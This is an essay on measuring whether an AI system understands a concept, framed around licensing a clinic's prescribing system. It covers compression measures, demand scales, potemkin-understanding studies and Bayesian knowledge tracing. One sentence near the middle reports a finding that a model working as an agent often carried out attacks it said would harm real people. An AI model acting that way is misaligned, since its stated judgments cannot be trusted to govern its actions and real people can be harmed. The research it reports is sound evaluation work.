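The same two philosophers offer a more mathematical measure of depth in their work on why people care about understanding. The history of astronomy illustrates it. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades with unprecedented precision, but he couldn't predict where they would go. Johannes Kepler found three laws in the records that let him work out each planet's path from a few numbers. Isaac Newton then found laws that explained Kepler's and also covered moons, comets and falling objects on Earth.

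At each step, astronomers needed fewer words and numbers to describe what they had seen. Queloz and Beckmann express this with a quantity from information theory called description length. If M is a model (here, any set of rules) and D is the data, the total is

L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the model. The model compresses the data if the total is less than L(D), the number of bits needed to write down the data with no model. L(D|M) measures how surprising the data is under the model. An outcome to which the model gave probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so an outcome given a probability of 99% takes about 0.01 bits, and one given 1% takes about 6.6.

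Suppose the data are whether each of 64 drugs is dangerous in asthma. With no rule, that takes one bit per drug, or 64 bits. A short rule, "all beta-blockers are dangerous and nothing else is", might take 20 bits to state. Suppose it is wrong about two drugs. One of them could be aspirin, which sets off attacks in some people with asthma. Naming one drug out of 64 takes six bits, since 2⁶ = 64, so the two exceptions add 12 bits. A longer rule that gets every drug right might take 40 bits. (The rules' lengths are invented, and the sums ignore the small cost of saying how many exceptions there are.)

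| Method | Bits for the rule | Bits for what the rule misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List without a rule | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Short rule with two exceptions | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Long rule without exceptions | 40 | 0 | 40 |

By this measure, the short rule is best. But Queloz and Beckmann let the weight on simplicity vary, and minimize L(D|M) + λL(M). A physicist looking for a unifying law might want a high λ, and an ethnographer studying one village a low one. At λ = 1, the short rule scores 32 and the long rule 40, so the short rule is better. At λ = 0.5, the short rule scores 22 and the long rule 20, so the long rule is better. The order reverses at λ = 0.6, so this ranking also depends on a choice of weights.

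A more serious drawback for a clinic is that the measure does not account for harm. An exception counts for six bits whether missing it causes a rash or a fatal attack. A clinic would need to weight each error by the damage it could do, and the result would no longer be a pure measure of understanding.

A short description may also come from the wrong pattern. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalog in shorthand. The new book is much shorter, but it doesn't help predict where Venus will be next month, because the stenographer has found patterns only in the notation. They therefore treat compression as a sign of understanding, not as understanding itself, and judge a model by how well it predicts future data. L(M) is also hard to measure for a language model. The model stores what it has learned about contraindications in weights that it also uses for countless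 other subjects, so it is unclear how many bits to attribute to this one.

Newton's understanding was deeper than Brahe's on any reasonable account. But this order isn't cumulative either, because a student who knows Newton's laws and nothing else about the planets can't say where Mars was on a given night in 1590, which a clerk with Brahe's catalog may be able to look up.

### Scales for what a task demands

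In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start with the questions, whereas the previous two schemes start with the system. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand a question can make, at levels from 0 (none) to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

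For example, in a well-known psychological test, the test-taker predicts where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This test might be at level 4 for modeling other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The team had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then worked toward a consensus. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. The team then ran 15 language models on the questions. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

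The separate scale for the amount of work is useful because a long task can look like a deep one. A patient's list of ten drugs requires no more insight than a single drug, but it gives a system more chances to go wrong. If the system is right about 98% of individual drugs and its errors are independent, it will get the whole list right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand and fitting an S-shaped logistic curve. They leave out questions that demand more on some other scale than on the one they are measuring. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of natural science.

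An ability of 4.3 is easy to misread as permission to rely on the model up to level 4. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

where a is the ability, d is the demand and s is the steepness. Take two hypothetical systems that both have an ability of 4.3, one with a gentle curve (s = 1.2) and the other with a steep one (s = 3):

| Level of demand | Success with the gentle curve | Success with the steep curve |
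|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 83% | 98% |
| 4 | 59% | 71% |
| 5 | 30% | 11% |

At level 3, the first system fails about one time in six and the second about one time in 50. If the clinic wants 99% success, it can use the first system only up to a demand of about 0.5 and the second up to about 2.8. So a clinic that knows a system's ability but not the steepness of its curve knows very little about how safe the system is. Steepness varied in the real data too, where the curves were steep for finding specific elements in a text and flatter for knowledge of social science. A 99% point read off a fitted curve also needs checking, because the ends of the curve depend heavily on the assumption that it is logistic.

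The curve loosens Guttman's strict rule that a system must pass everything below its level. It requires only that the system's chance of success rise as the demand falls.

These scales also give a system an ability profile, with a separate score for each scale, which shows differences that a single grade would hide. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2. Comparing averages would suggest success, since the system's mean ability is 2.25 and the task's mean demand is 1.25. In the study, larger models were stronger mainly on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason step by step were stronger on logic, quantities and, more surprisingly, modeling other minds.

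The researchers tested whether the demand levels could predict a model's success on questions it had not yet answered. For each of the 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the 19 numbers. They compared it with a language model trained on the question text and with a predictor that used averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words). The table gives the chance that each method rates a question the tested model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

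| What was new in the test | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the demand levels grows as the questions become less familiar, which is encouraging because a clinic's requests will differ from any benchmark. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about one percentage point on new questions and four on new benchmarks. But a score of 0.75 means that, given one success and one failure from a new benchmark, the predictor rates the failure as the likelier success a quarter of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which requests a doctor should look at first, but not to justify leaving the doctor out. The models in the study were much weaker than those of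 late 2026, yet the best of them often succeeded at level 5, so the scales need harder questions to be useful for current systems.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the method to workplace tasks in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They profiled six AI systems on their own set of 18 capabilities, which covered memory, the control of attention and plans, objects and space, and social life. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability was to their work. The AI systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, so the choice of task may matter more than the choice of vendor.

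Prunty and colleagues compare a capability to an athlete's ability to clear a two-meter bar, which is a better guide to her next jump than her having cleared 85% of her past ones. But their workplace scores weight each capability by its importance and let strength in one make up for weakness in another, without checking whether a system reaches the level needed on each. Suppose a job needs at least level 3 on two capabilities, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. A system with levels 5 and 1 scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and beats a system with 3.5 on both, although only the second can do the job. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

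They asked about importance because rating the demands of every task in an organization would take too much work. A clinic with one narrow task could instead apply the rubrics to a few hundred real renewal requests, find the highest demand each kind of request makes on each scale, and compare these with the system's curves one by one.

### Passing the higher level and failing the lower

The best recent test of whether AI systems follow a cumulative order is *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a task for children. The child sees a picture of a stack of identical objects, some hidden behind others, and has to say how many there are. Rim, Long and colleagues generated roughly 80,000 such scenes and broke the task into nine smaller ones, such as counting the columns, layers, visible objects and objects in the top layer. They gave the tasks to people and to models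 that can process images, and asked each question separately, so no answer could build on an earlier one.

People who got the total right also tended to get the simpler parts right, as developmental psychology predicts. The best models often got the total right but failed on the parts, like system E in the invented table.

How much this matters depends on which smaller task the model fails. Rim and colleagues don't claim that every smaller task is a necessary step toward the total. A model, like a person, might count the objects correctly without counting columns. Failures on other tasks are harder to excuse. Counting the objects directly beneath the top ones requires knowing which ones are on top. A model that gets that count right but the top ones wrong has either reached the answer in an odd way or been lucky, and luck is quite possible when most answers are small whole numbers.

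Before licensing an AI system, the clinic has to test the easy tasks as well as the hard one. A tester might take the easy ones for granted because that is sensible with people. An examiner who has heard a medical student explain a rare drug interaction doesn't go on to ask whether the student can tell a tablet's dose from the number of tablets in the box. Rim and colleagues also found that the gap can shrink. When they trained models on reasoning that went through the smaller tasks and then rewarded correct totals, the models got better at both. A clinic that finds a missing lower level may be able to ask the vendor to fix it.

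### Whether every mind climbs in the same order

Even if each system followed an order of its own, a common scale would need the orders to match. Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, gives a simple proof that they need not. In this theory, a mind has some concepts to start with and a set of rules, each of which makes a new concept available once the mind has certain others. Two minds both start with counting and both end up with multiplication:

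- The first gets addition from counting, then arrays (objects in rows and columns) from addition, and multiplication from the two together.
- The second gets arrays from counting, then addition from arrays, and multiplication from the two together.

After one step, the first mind has counting and addition, and the second has counting and arrays. If a depth scheme puts addition below arrays, the second mind breaks the pattern by passing the higher level and failing the lower. Reversing the order creates the same problem for the first mind. Each mind has a concept the other lacks, so there is no good answer to which of them understands arithmetic better.

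This shows only that language models and people could learn in different orders. The theory also simplifies by assuming that a mind has a concept completely or not at all and never loses one, whereas a network can lose an ability when developers train it further. Even so, we can't assume that a model will fit a scheme based on how people learn.

Since both minds have counting first and multiplication last, a partial remedy is to merge the two disputed levels into one that requires both addition and arrays. The new scale has only three levels and can't tell the two minds apart after their first step, but it doesn't misplace either of them. The clinic could do the same with its four levels by requiring a system to pass both recall and work with records before it gets credit for either.

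### One ladder and many mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, raise a more basic objection to ranking a system's understanding on a single scale. People usually treat someone's understanding of a subject as one thing that supports many abilities, so they take a good explanation as a sign of the other abilities and a bad one as a sign that those are missing. Queloz and Beckmann argue that neither inference is safe with language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to every answer.

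They compare a model to a jury in which a new panel arrives each morning, reads the earlier panels' notes and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, and others judge by a witness's manner. The jury's single verdict may be right even if most jurors reasoned badly, or wrong even if a few worked out exactly what happened. Likewise, a model can answer well because several shallow mechanisms happen to agree, or badly because other mechanisms outweigh a sound procedure.

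Queloz and Beckmann accept that human brains also do many things at once, but argue that in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough for the ordinary inferences to work. They also regard the mixture of mechanisms as partly useful, since a second mechanism can produce the right answer when the first fails.

One proposal is to attribute understanding to a model when it has sound circuitry that it reliably uses in the right cases and that controls the output. A ladder ranks a system by its best mechanism, so it records at most the first of these conditions. The other two matter just as much for a license. Suppose a system has a perfect circuit for contraindications, uses it in 90% of cases, and bases its answer on it in 90% of those. The circuit then decides 81% of renewals. If the shallower mechanisms that decide the other 19% are right 70% of the time, the system gets 0.81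 + 0.19 × 0.70, or about 94%, right. A simpler system that looks up each of the clinic's 40 drugs in a memorized list and is right 97% of the time would rank lower on the ladder but make about half as many mistakes.

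## Testing a concept by asking questions

A clinic will get most of its evidence about how well its system understands contraindication from some kind of exam, and any exam covers only a tiny part of what the system may face. Teachers' exams have the same limitation. A pupil who can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables rarely has to sort a hundred poems as well. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why a few questions are enough to judge whether a person understands a concept, then test whether the same is true for language models.

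### Why a short exam works for people

Their framework treats a concept as a rule for sorting strings of text. Let X be all the strings that bear on the concept, such as poems that may or may not be haiku. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, which includes f* and the usual misunderstandings. F_l is the corresponding set for language models.

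For instance, someone might believe that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. The table adds two invented misunderstandings and shows how each person judges three poems.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Poem with 5, 8 and 5 | Poem with 6, 6 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
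| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A teacher needs only the first and last poems to test a pupil. A pupil with the 5-8-5 rule rejects the first, and pupils with either of the other wrong rules accept the last, so anyone who judges both correctly has the right rule. Neither poem is enough alone. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a keystone, defined formally as a minimal set S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on every string in S must be f* itself.

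Suppose a language model accepts the first two poems and rejects the last. It passes the exam, yet it would mistake a 5-8-5 poem for a haiku. No pupil in the table makes this combination of judgments. Three poems allow 2³ = 8 combinations, while 20 poems allow more than a million, of which about 262,000 agree with the correct rule on any two poems. If a test-taker could have any of these interpretations, the teacher would have to ask about all 20 poems. A short exam works only because people misunderstand haiku in a few predictable ways.

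A model that passes a keystone despite interpreting the concept wrongly has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only facades. They show that keystones are valid tests for language models if F_l = F_h, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. (It would be enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h.) If this condition fails, a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should still get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But nobody can then infer from a pass that the model will handle other uses of the concept, which is the inference the clinic needs.

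A clinic could in principle design a keystone for machines by cataloging the ways its system goes wrong and choosing questions that detect each one. It would have to update the catalog with every new version of the system.

### From defining to using

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone and checked whether models could use the concepts they had defined. They tested seven models that were current in early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Apart from defining each of these 32 concepts, the models had three tasks:

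- Classifying meant deciding whether an example was an instance of the concept.
- Generating meant writing an instance under constraints, such as a paradox about friendship that includes dialogue and the word "gravity".
- Editing meant changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but were much worse at using them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to write in one, and then recognized that its lines didn't rhyme.

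The potemkin rate is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the first figure is on a different scale. Classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get half of them wrong. The researchers doubled the error rate on this task so that 1 would mean chance level. The models got 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, compared with 40% on each of the other two tasks, so they made the fewest mistakes on the task with the highest potemkin rate.

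Doubling the error rate estimates the share of questions a model had to guess. If the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets (1 − k)/2 of them wrong, and doubling this gives 1 − k. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. The post's corrected table mistakenly halves the rates for generating and editing too, which supports the second objection.

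The results look quite different when we separate the three fields. These are plain error rates after a correct definition, averaged over the seven models:

| Field | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognizing examples in game theory and worst at producing them, while the reverse was true for psychological biases. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing figure mostly reflects that field.

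### Models that grade themselves

A high potemkin rate could have two causes. A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, like the pupil with the 5-8-5 rule, or it might have no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each text to the model that had written it and asked whether the text was an instance. The pupil would pass this test perfectly by writing 5-8-5 poems and then accepting them.

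The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's verdict conflicts with what it set out to write. The overall score was 0.22, or a conflict in 11% of cases. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than a coin toss. A high score is also a problem for the framework, which treats an interpretation as a function that gives each string a single value. A model that writes a poem as a haiku and then denies that it is one has no single interpretation of "haiku" to compare with f*.

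The researchers then extended self-grading into an automatic test that works in any field with an answer key. The test starts with a question from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions. If the model answers it correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and produces slightly wrong answers as well. It then grades all the answers, and each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then made up a case in which one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers, and correctly concluded that the two people were third cousins. When grading that answer, however, it marked it wrong.

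The overall rate was 0.62. This figure is also doubled, so 31% of the grades were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound. They argue that an unexpected grade shows the model has misunderstood something, whether the answer or the grade is wrong, and that the test misses every wrong answer the model accepts.

The argument assumes that every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept, which is doubtful. Under the instructions, the model was to accept an answer only if all the reasoning was correct, so a strict grader might reject a right answer for a clumsy step. A model that tried to make an answer wrong and failed would also lose a point for accurately grading it as correct. Strictness might help explain why o3-mini, which showed almost no incoherence, had a higher rate on this test than GPT-4o (0.66 against 0.46). The 0.62 is good evidence that these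 models often contradicted themselves, but weaker evidence of how many concepts they misunderstood.

### What the failures prove

Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. They support this with hand-picked mistakes, but they had no comparison group of people. As *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out, students often memorize definitions that they can't apply. Plenty of people could learn that an anacoluthon is a sudden break in grammatical structure and still miss one in a paragraph. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. If people who gave correct definitions misclassified 10% of the examples, their potemkin rate would be 0.20, and the models' 0.55 would be a worse case of a problem people also have.

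A human baseline would help to settle whether models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. The clinic doesn't need one, because it needs to know only whether this system's definitions predict its decisions. In the experiment, 211 of the 224 definitions were correct, so they could hardly predict which concepts a model could use.

A longer exam helped only modestly in a simulation by Mancoridis and colleagues. To pass, a model had to classify examples correctly as well as define the concept, and they measured how often a model that passed would get ten further questions right. We should expect small gains if errors are spread across all the concepts. A model that is right 80% of the time on every concept has about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.8¹⁰), however many it got right beforehand. If it had instead mastered some concepts and knew nothing about others, a few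 more questions would have been enough to distinguish them.

Some of the errors may belong to the graders. The researchers judged the definitions and much of the literary work themselves, computer programs checked the games that models generated or edited, and psychologists hired through a freelancing site judged the biases. If a model is wrong on a share m of two-way questions and the official answers are wrong on a share e, independently, then the measured error rate is

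m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e

If graders are wrong 10% of the time (e = 10%), a perfect model would appear to be wrong 10% of the time and have a potemkin rate of 0.20. A measured error rate of 27.5% would correspond to a true error rate of about 22%, so grader errors of this size would explain some of the result but not most of it. The labels for psychological biases deserve the most suspicion, because three psychologists decided by majority vote whether a Reddit poster showed, for example, "naive cynicism", and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

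A model can also fail at a task for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Some of the game theory tasks required the model to construct a game in which a player chooses one action with a stated probability at equilibrium, which takes algebra as well as an idea of what an equilibrium is. Writing a haiku requires counting syllables, which may be hard for a program that receives text as tokens. A model that fails for such reasons resembles Kelp's dyslexic student. The remedy depends on the cause of the failure. A calculator might be enough to fix the algebra, while a model with the wrong idea of an equilibrium needs more training.

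### How much help closes the gap

One way to investigate why a model fails is to give it some help and see whether it recovers. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) does this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want and how this affects their behavior. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are moldy. Three separate questions ask whether Mary is likely to know about the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether this was reasonable. The benchmark has 1,147 such stories, and guessing would score 50% on each question.

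| Model | Recognizes what the person knows | Predicts what the person will do | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% |

Llama almost always recognized that someone like Mary was unaware of the problem, but it usually predicted that she would act as if she knew. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so something was biasing Llama toward the wrong answer. Saxena and colleagues found that some failed predictions reflected what the model knew about the world instead of what the character knew.

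The simplest help was to ask the model what Mary knew, then place that question and the model's answer before the next question as a reminder. This raised the accuracy of Llama's predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%. The researchers also tried briefly training the model on an answered question from a similar story, undoing the training before the next case. This raised accuracy to 69.7% when combined with the reminder, but only to 37.1% without it.

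The reminder adds no new facts about the story, so much of Llama's failure came from not using a belief that it could already identify. Saxena and colleagues do not conclude that all the necessary knowledge was there from the start, since the answered questions may have supplied some. Recovery was also uneven. An answered example in the prompt raised Llama's predictions to 66.0% but lowered its judgments of reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. GPT-oss stayed below chance on those judgments with every kind of help, reaching at most 42.2%.

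These models are small, and every question was multiple choice. But Saxena and colleagues cite earlier work by Gu and colleagues in which the much larger GPT-4o's score on predicting behavior rose from 49.5% to 82.8% when it was given a reminder. The clinic could similarly have its system list a patient's contraindications before deciding on a renewal. It would then have to test the system with that step in place and license it only in that form.

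The gap is sometimes reversed. On longer stories in which beliefs change over five scenes, Qwen did 7.3 percentage points better on questions about how mental states relate and change than on questions about a character's state in a single scene. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger reversal in tests with simple rule-governed machines. DeepSeek-R1 got 96% of steps right when tracing a machine's behavior forward but scored only 32% when naming the inputs necessary for a result. A prescribing system with this weakness might correctly refuse a renewal but cite the wrong entry in the patient's record as the reason. An exam that asked only for explanations would underrate the system, though a doctor who had to act on the explanation would have good reason to worry.

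### Newer models and unfamiliar rules

The closest recent counterpart to the potemkin tests, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), uses concepts that a model can't look up in a textbook. It takes 400 puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies that rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* tests five other uses of each rule. A model had to define the rule by writing a program, classify five pairs of grids, generate a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work backward from a result to a possible starting grid. The last two columns of the table cover only puzzles for which the model's program handled all the original examples.

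| Model | Solved the ordinary puzzle | Passed all five other uses | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 2.8% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 7.5% | 17.7% |

The error rates are well below those of the early-2025 models. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but these results give no reason to assume that a late-2026 system still gets a quarter of such classifications wrong. The ordinary score is a poor guide to the other results, since Kimi solved the fewest puzzles but did about as well as Claude on the full set of uses.

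Part of the drop from the first column to the second is arithmetic. GPT-5.4 passed the five uses at rates between 74% and 85%, and if its successes had been independent, it would have passed all five on only 34% of puzzles. It actually passed all five on 47%, so success in one use makes success in the others more likely. A right answer about a concept is therefore evidence about other uses of it, but falls far short of the guarantee a keystone is supposed to give.

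Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. The researchers take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correct program is bound to disagree with most wrong answers. It does rule out that most of the mistakes came from consistently following a slightly faulty program. The error rates in the table are a better measure of how often a model breaks a rule it has stated.

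The public puzzles probably overstate the models' ability, since some of the models had trained on them. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five uses more than 8% of the time. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague other than its creator could solve it. But it ran no formal study of how people do on the five uses, so this test also lacks a human baseline.

The most useful result for designing an exam is that a mix of tests exposed failures more often than one kind of test repeated. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had initially passed every kind of test, five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five tests of the same kind. The advantage is small and nearly disappears without the generation task, so that task seems especially worth including. The clinic could ask its system to define contraindication, sort cases, invent a patient who should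 not get a given drug, and change one detail in a record so that a dangerous renewal becomes safe.

A license covers how a system acts, which even a varied exam doesn't measure. At the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) found that a model working as an agent often carried out attacks even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

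## Estimating mastery from a series of answers

An exam gives the clinic a list of right and wrong answers, but any right answer may be a guess and any wrong one may be a careless mistake. Tutoring software has dealt with this problem for decades, because after each exercise it must decide whether a student can move on or needs more practice. The usual method is knowledge tracing, which estimates from the sequence of answers whether a learner has mastered a skill.

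### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe a tutor for beginning programmers. They divided programming into several hundred small rules, and the tutor kept a separate estimate of whether the student had learned each one. Their method takes its name from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It treats each rule as either learned or not learned, assumes that students never forget, and uses four numbers:

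| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | Prior | The chance that the student knows the rule before the first exercise |
| T | Learning rate | The chance that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it during an exercise |
| G | Guess | The chance of a right answer without mastery |
| S | Slip | The chance of a wrong answer despite mastery |

If L is the current estimate, the formulas in *Modeling Student Knowledge* by Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) amount to the following. After a right answer, the estimate becomes

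L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after a wrong one it becomes

L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The tutor then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the rule:

L_next = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The chance that the next answer will be right is L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G, using the latest value of L.

Suppose the clinic chooses a prior of 0.30, a guess of 0.20 and a slip of 0.10 for "contraindication", and sets T to zero because its system doesn't learn between questions. Imagine 1,000 such systems, 300 of which have mastered the concept. On the first question, 270 of those 300 answer correctly, and 140 of the other 700 guess correctly. Of the 410 systems with a right answer, 270, or 66%, have mastered the concept. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

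| Answers so far | Estimated chance of mastery | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| One right | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Two right | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Three right | 0.975 | 0.88 |
| Three right, then one wrong | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Tutors usually declare mastery at 0.95, so the system would pass after only three questions. The result depends heavily on the guess rate. With yes-or-no questions and a guess rate of 0.50, the system would need seven right answers in a row. If a system without the concept were more likely to answer correctly than one with it, a right answer would lower the estimate. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, a mathematical analysis, finds that the method behaves as intended only within a certain range of parameters.

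### Mastery is not reliability

After three right answers, the clinic can be 97.5% sure that the system has mastered the concept, but there is still about a one in eight chance that the next answer will be wrong. Mastery here means that the system belongs to a group that slips on 10% of questions. Even if the clinic were certain of mastery, it should expect 100 errors in 1,000 renewals. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would not prevent these errors, because they come from the slip rate.

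The estimate can also approach certainty for a system that fails often. A system that gets 35 of 50 questions right receives an estimate above 0.999, although it was wrong 30% of the time. This happens because the method allows for only two kinds of examinee, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 20% of the time, and the first is far more likely to score 35 out of 50. With these settings, any system that is right more than about 58% of the time will pass if the exam goes on long enough.

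Real students also showed the difference between mastery and reliability. Corbett and colleagues report on 25 students who practiced with the programming tutor until the mastery estimate for every rule had reached 0.95. The method predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three later tests, but the students scored 88%, 81% and 81%. The method was still useful for teaching, since 56% of these students reached 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of a group that did only the required exercises.

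The researchers looked for reasons the predictions were too high. They ruled out poor motivation, since the students who fell short had worked longer on the test than the others, and they found no sign of forgetting. They concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, such as choosing an operation because the tutor's display of skills hadn't yet checked it off. The weaker a student's factual knowledge, the more the method overestimated their score. In a later study, the team added feedback that explained the underlying facts. Students needed about as many problems as before to reach the same mastery threshold, but they scored 96% instead of 86% on the relevant test, which they took without the tutor's help.

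Corbett and Anderson acknowledged that they could track how students manipulated symbols but not directly whether the students understood what they were doing. An AI system could also give correct answers without understanding the concept. If the people who write the clinic's test cases tend to put the dangerous diagnosis in the last sentence, a system could pass by reading only that sentence, then approve propranolol for a woman whose asthma appears on page two of her record.

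### Predicting the next answer

Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a neural network to predict a student's answers without a separate estimate of mastery. The network reads the student's answers one at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, after each one. It uses these numbers to compute the chance that the student will answer each possible next question correctly. The network learns from the records of many earlier students, so nobody has to choose a guess or slip rate.

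But the hidden state is hard to interpret, and *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes that one can't read a student's level of mastery from it. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) instead estimates mastery of a skill by averaging the predicted chances of success over all the questions the student has answered on it. It also mentions that in the original method a right answer sometimes lowered the predicted chance of success, which later versions corrected.

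A forecast of the next answer is closer to what the clinic wants than a probability of hidden mastery. But the network only forecasts the answer to another exam question, and it has learned only from the kinds of questions and examinees in its records. A clinic with one new system and 500 answers has nothing to train the network on.

Researchers also disagree about how much the extra complexity helps. In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) argue that the neural method doesn't owe its success to discovering new representations of knowledge, and that simpler methods like the Bayesian one can perform as well and are easier to interpret. A recent comparison doesn't support the claim of equal performance for the basic four-number version of the Bayesian method.

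### One threshold, six methods

*One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, October 2026) compared six methods of knowledge tracing on four public sets of student records. It measured how many student-skill sequences (one student's answers on one skill) would reach each of 12 thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99. The table gives the results for two of the methods at a threshold of 0.80, along with the chance that each method rates an answer that turned out right above one that turned out wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

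| Student records | Advance under Bayesian tracing | Advance under deep tracing | Bayesian accuracy | Deep accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
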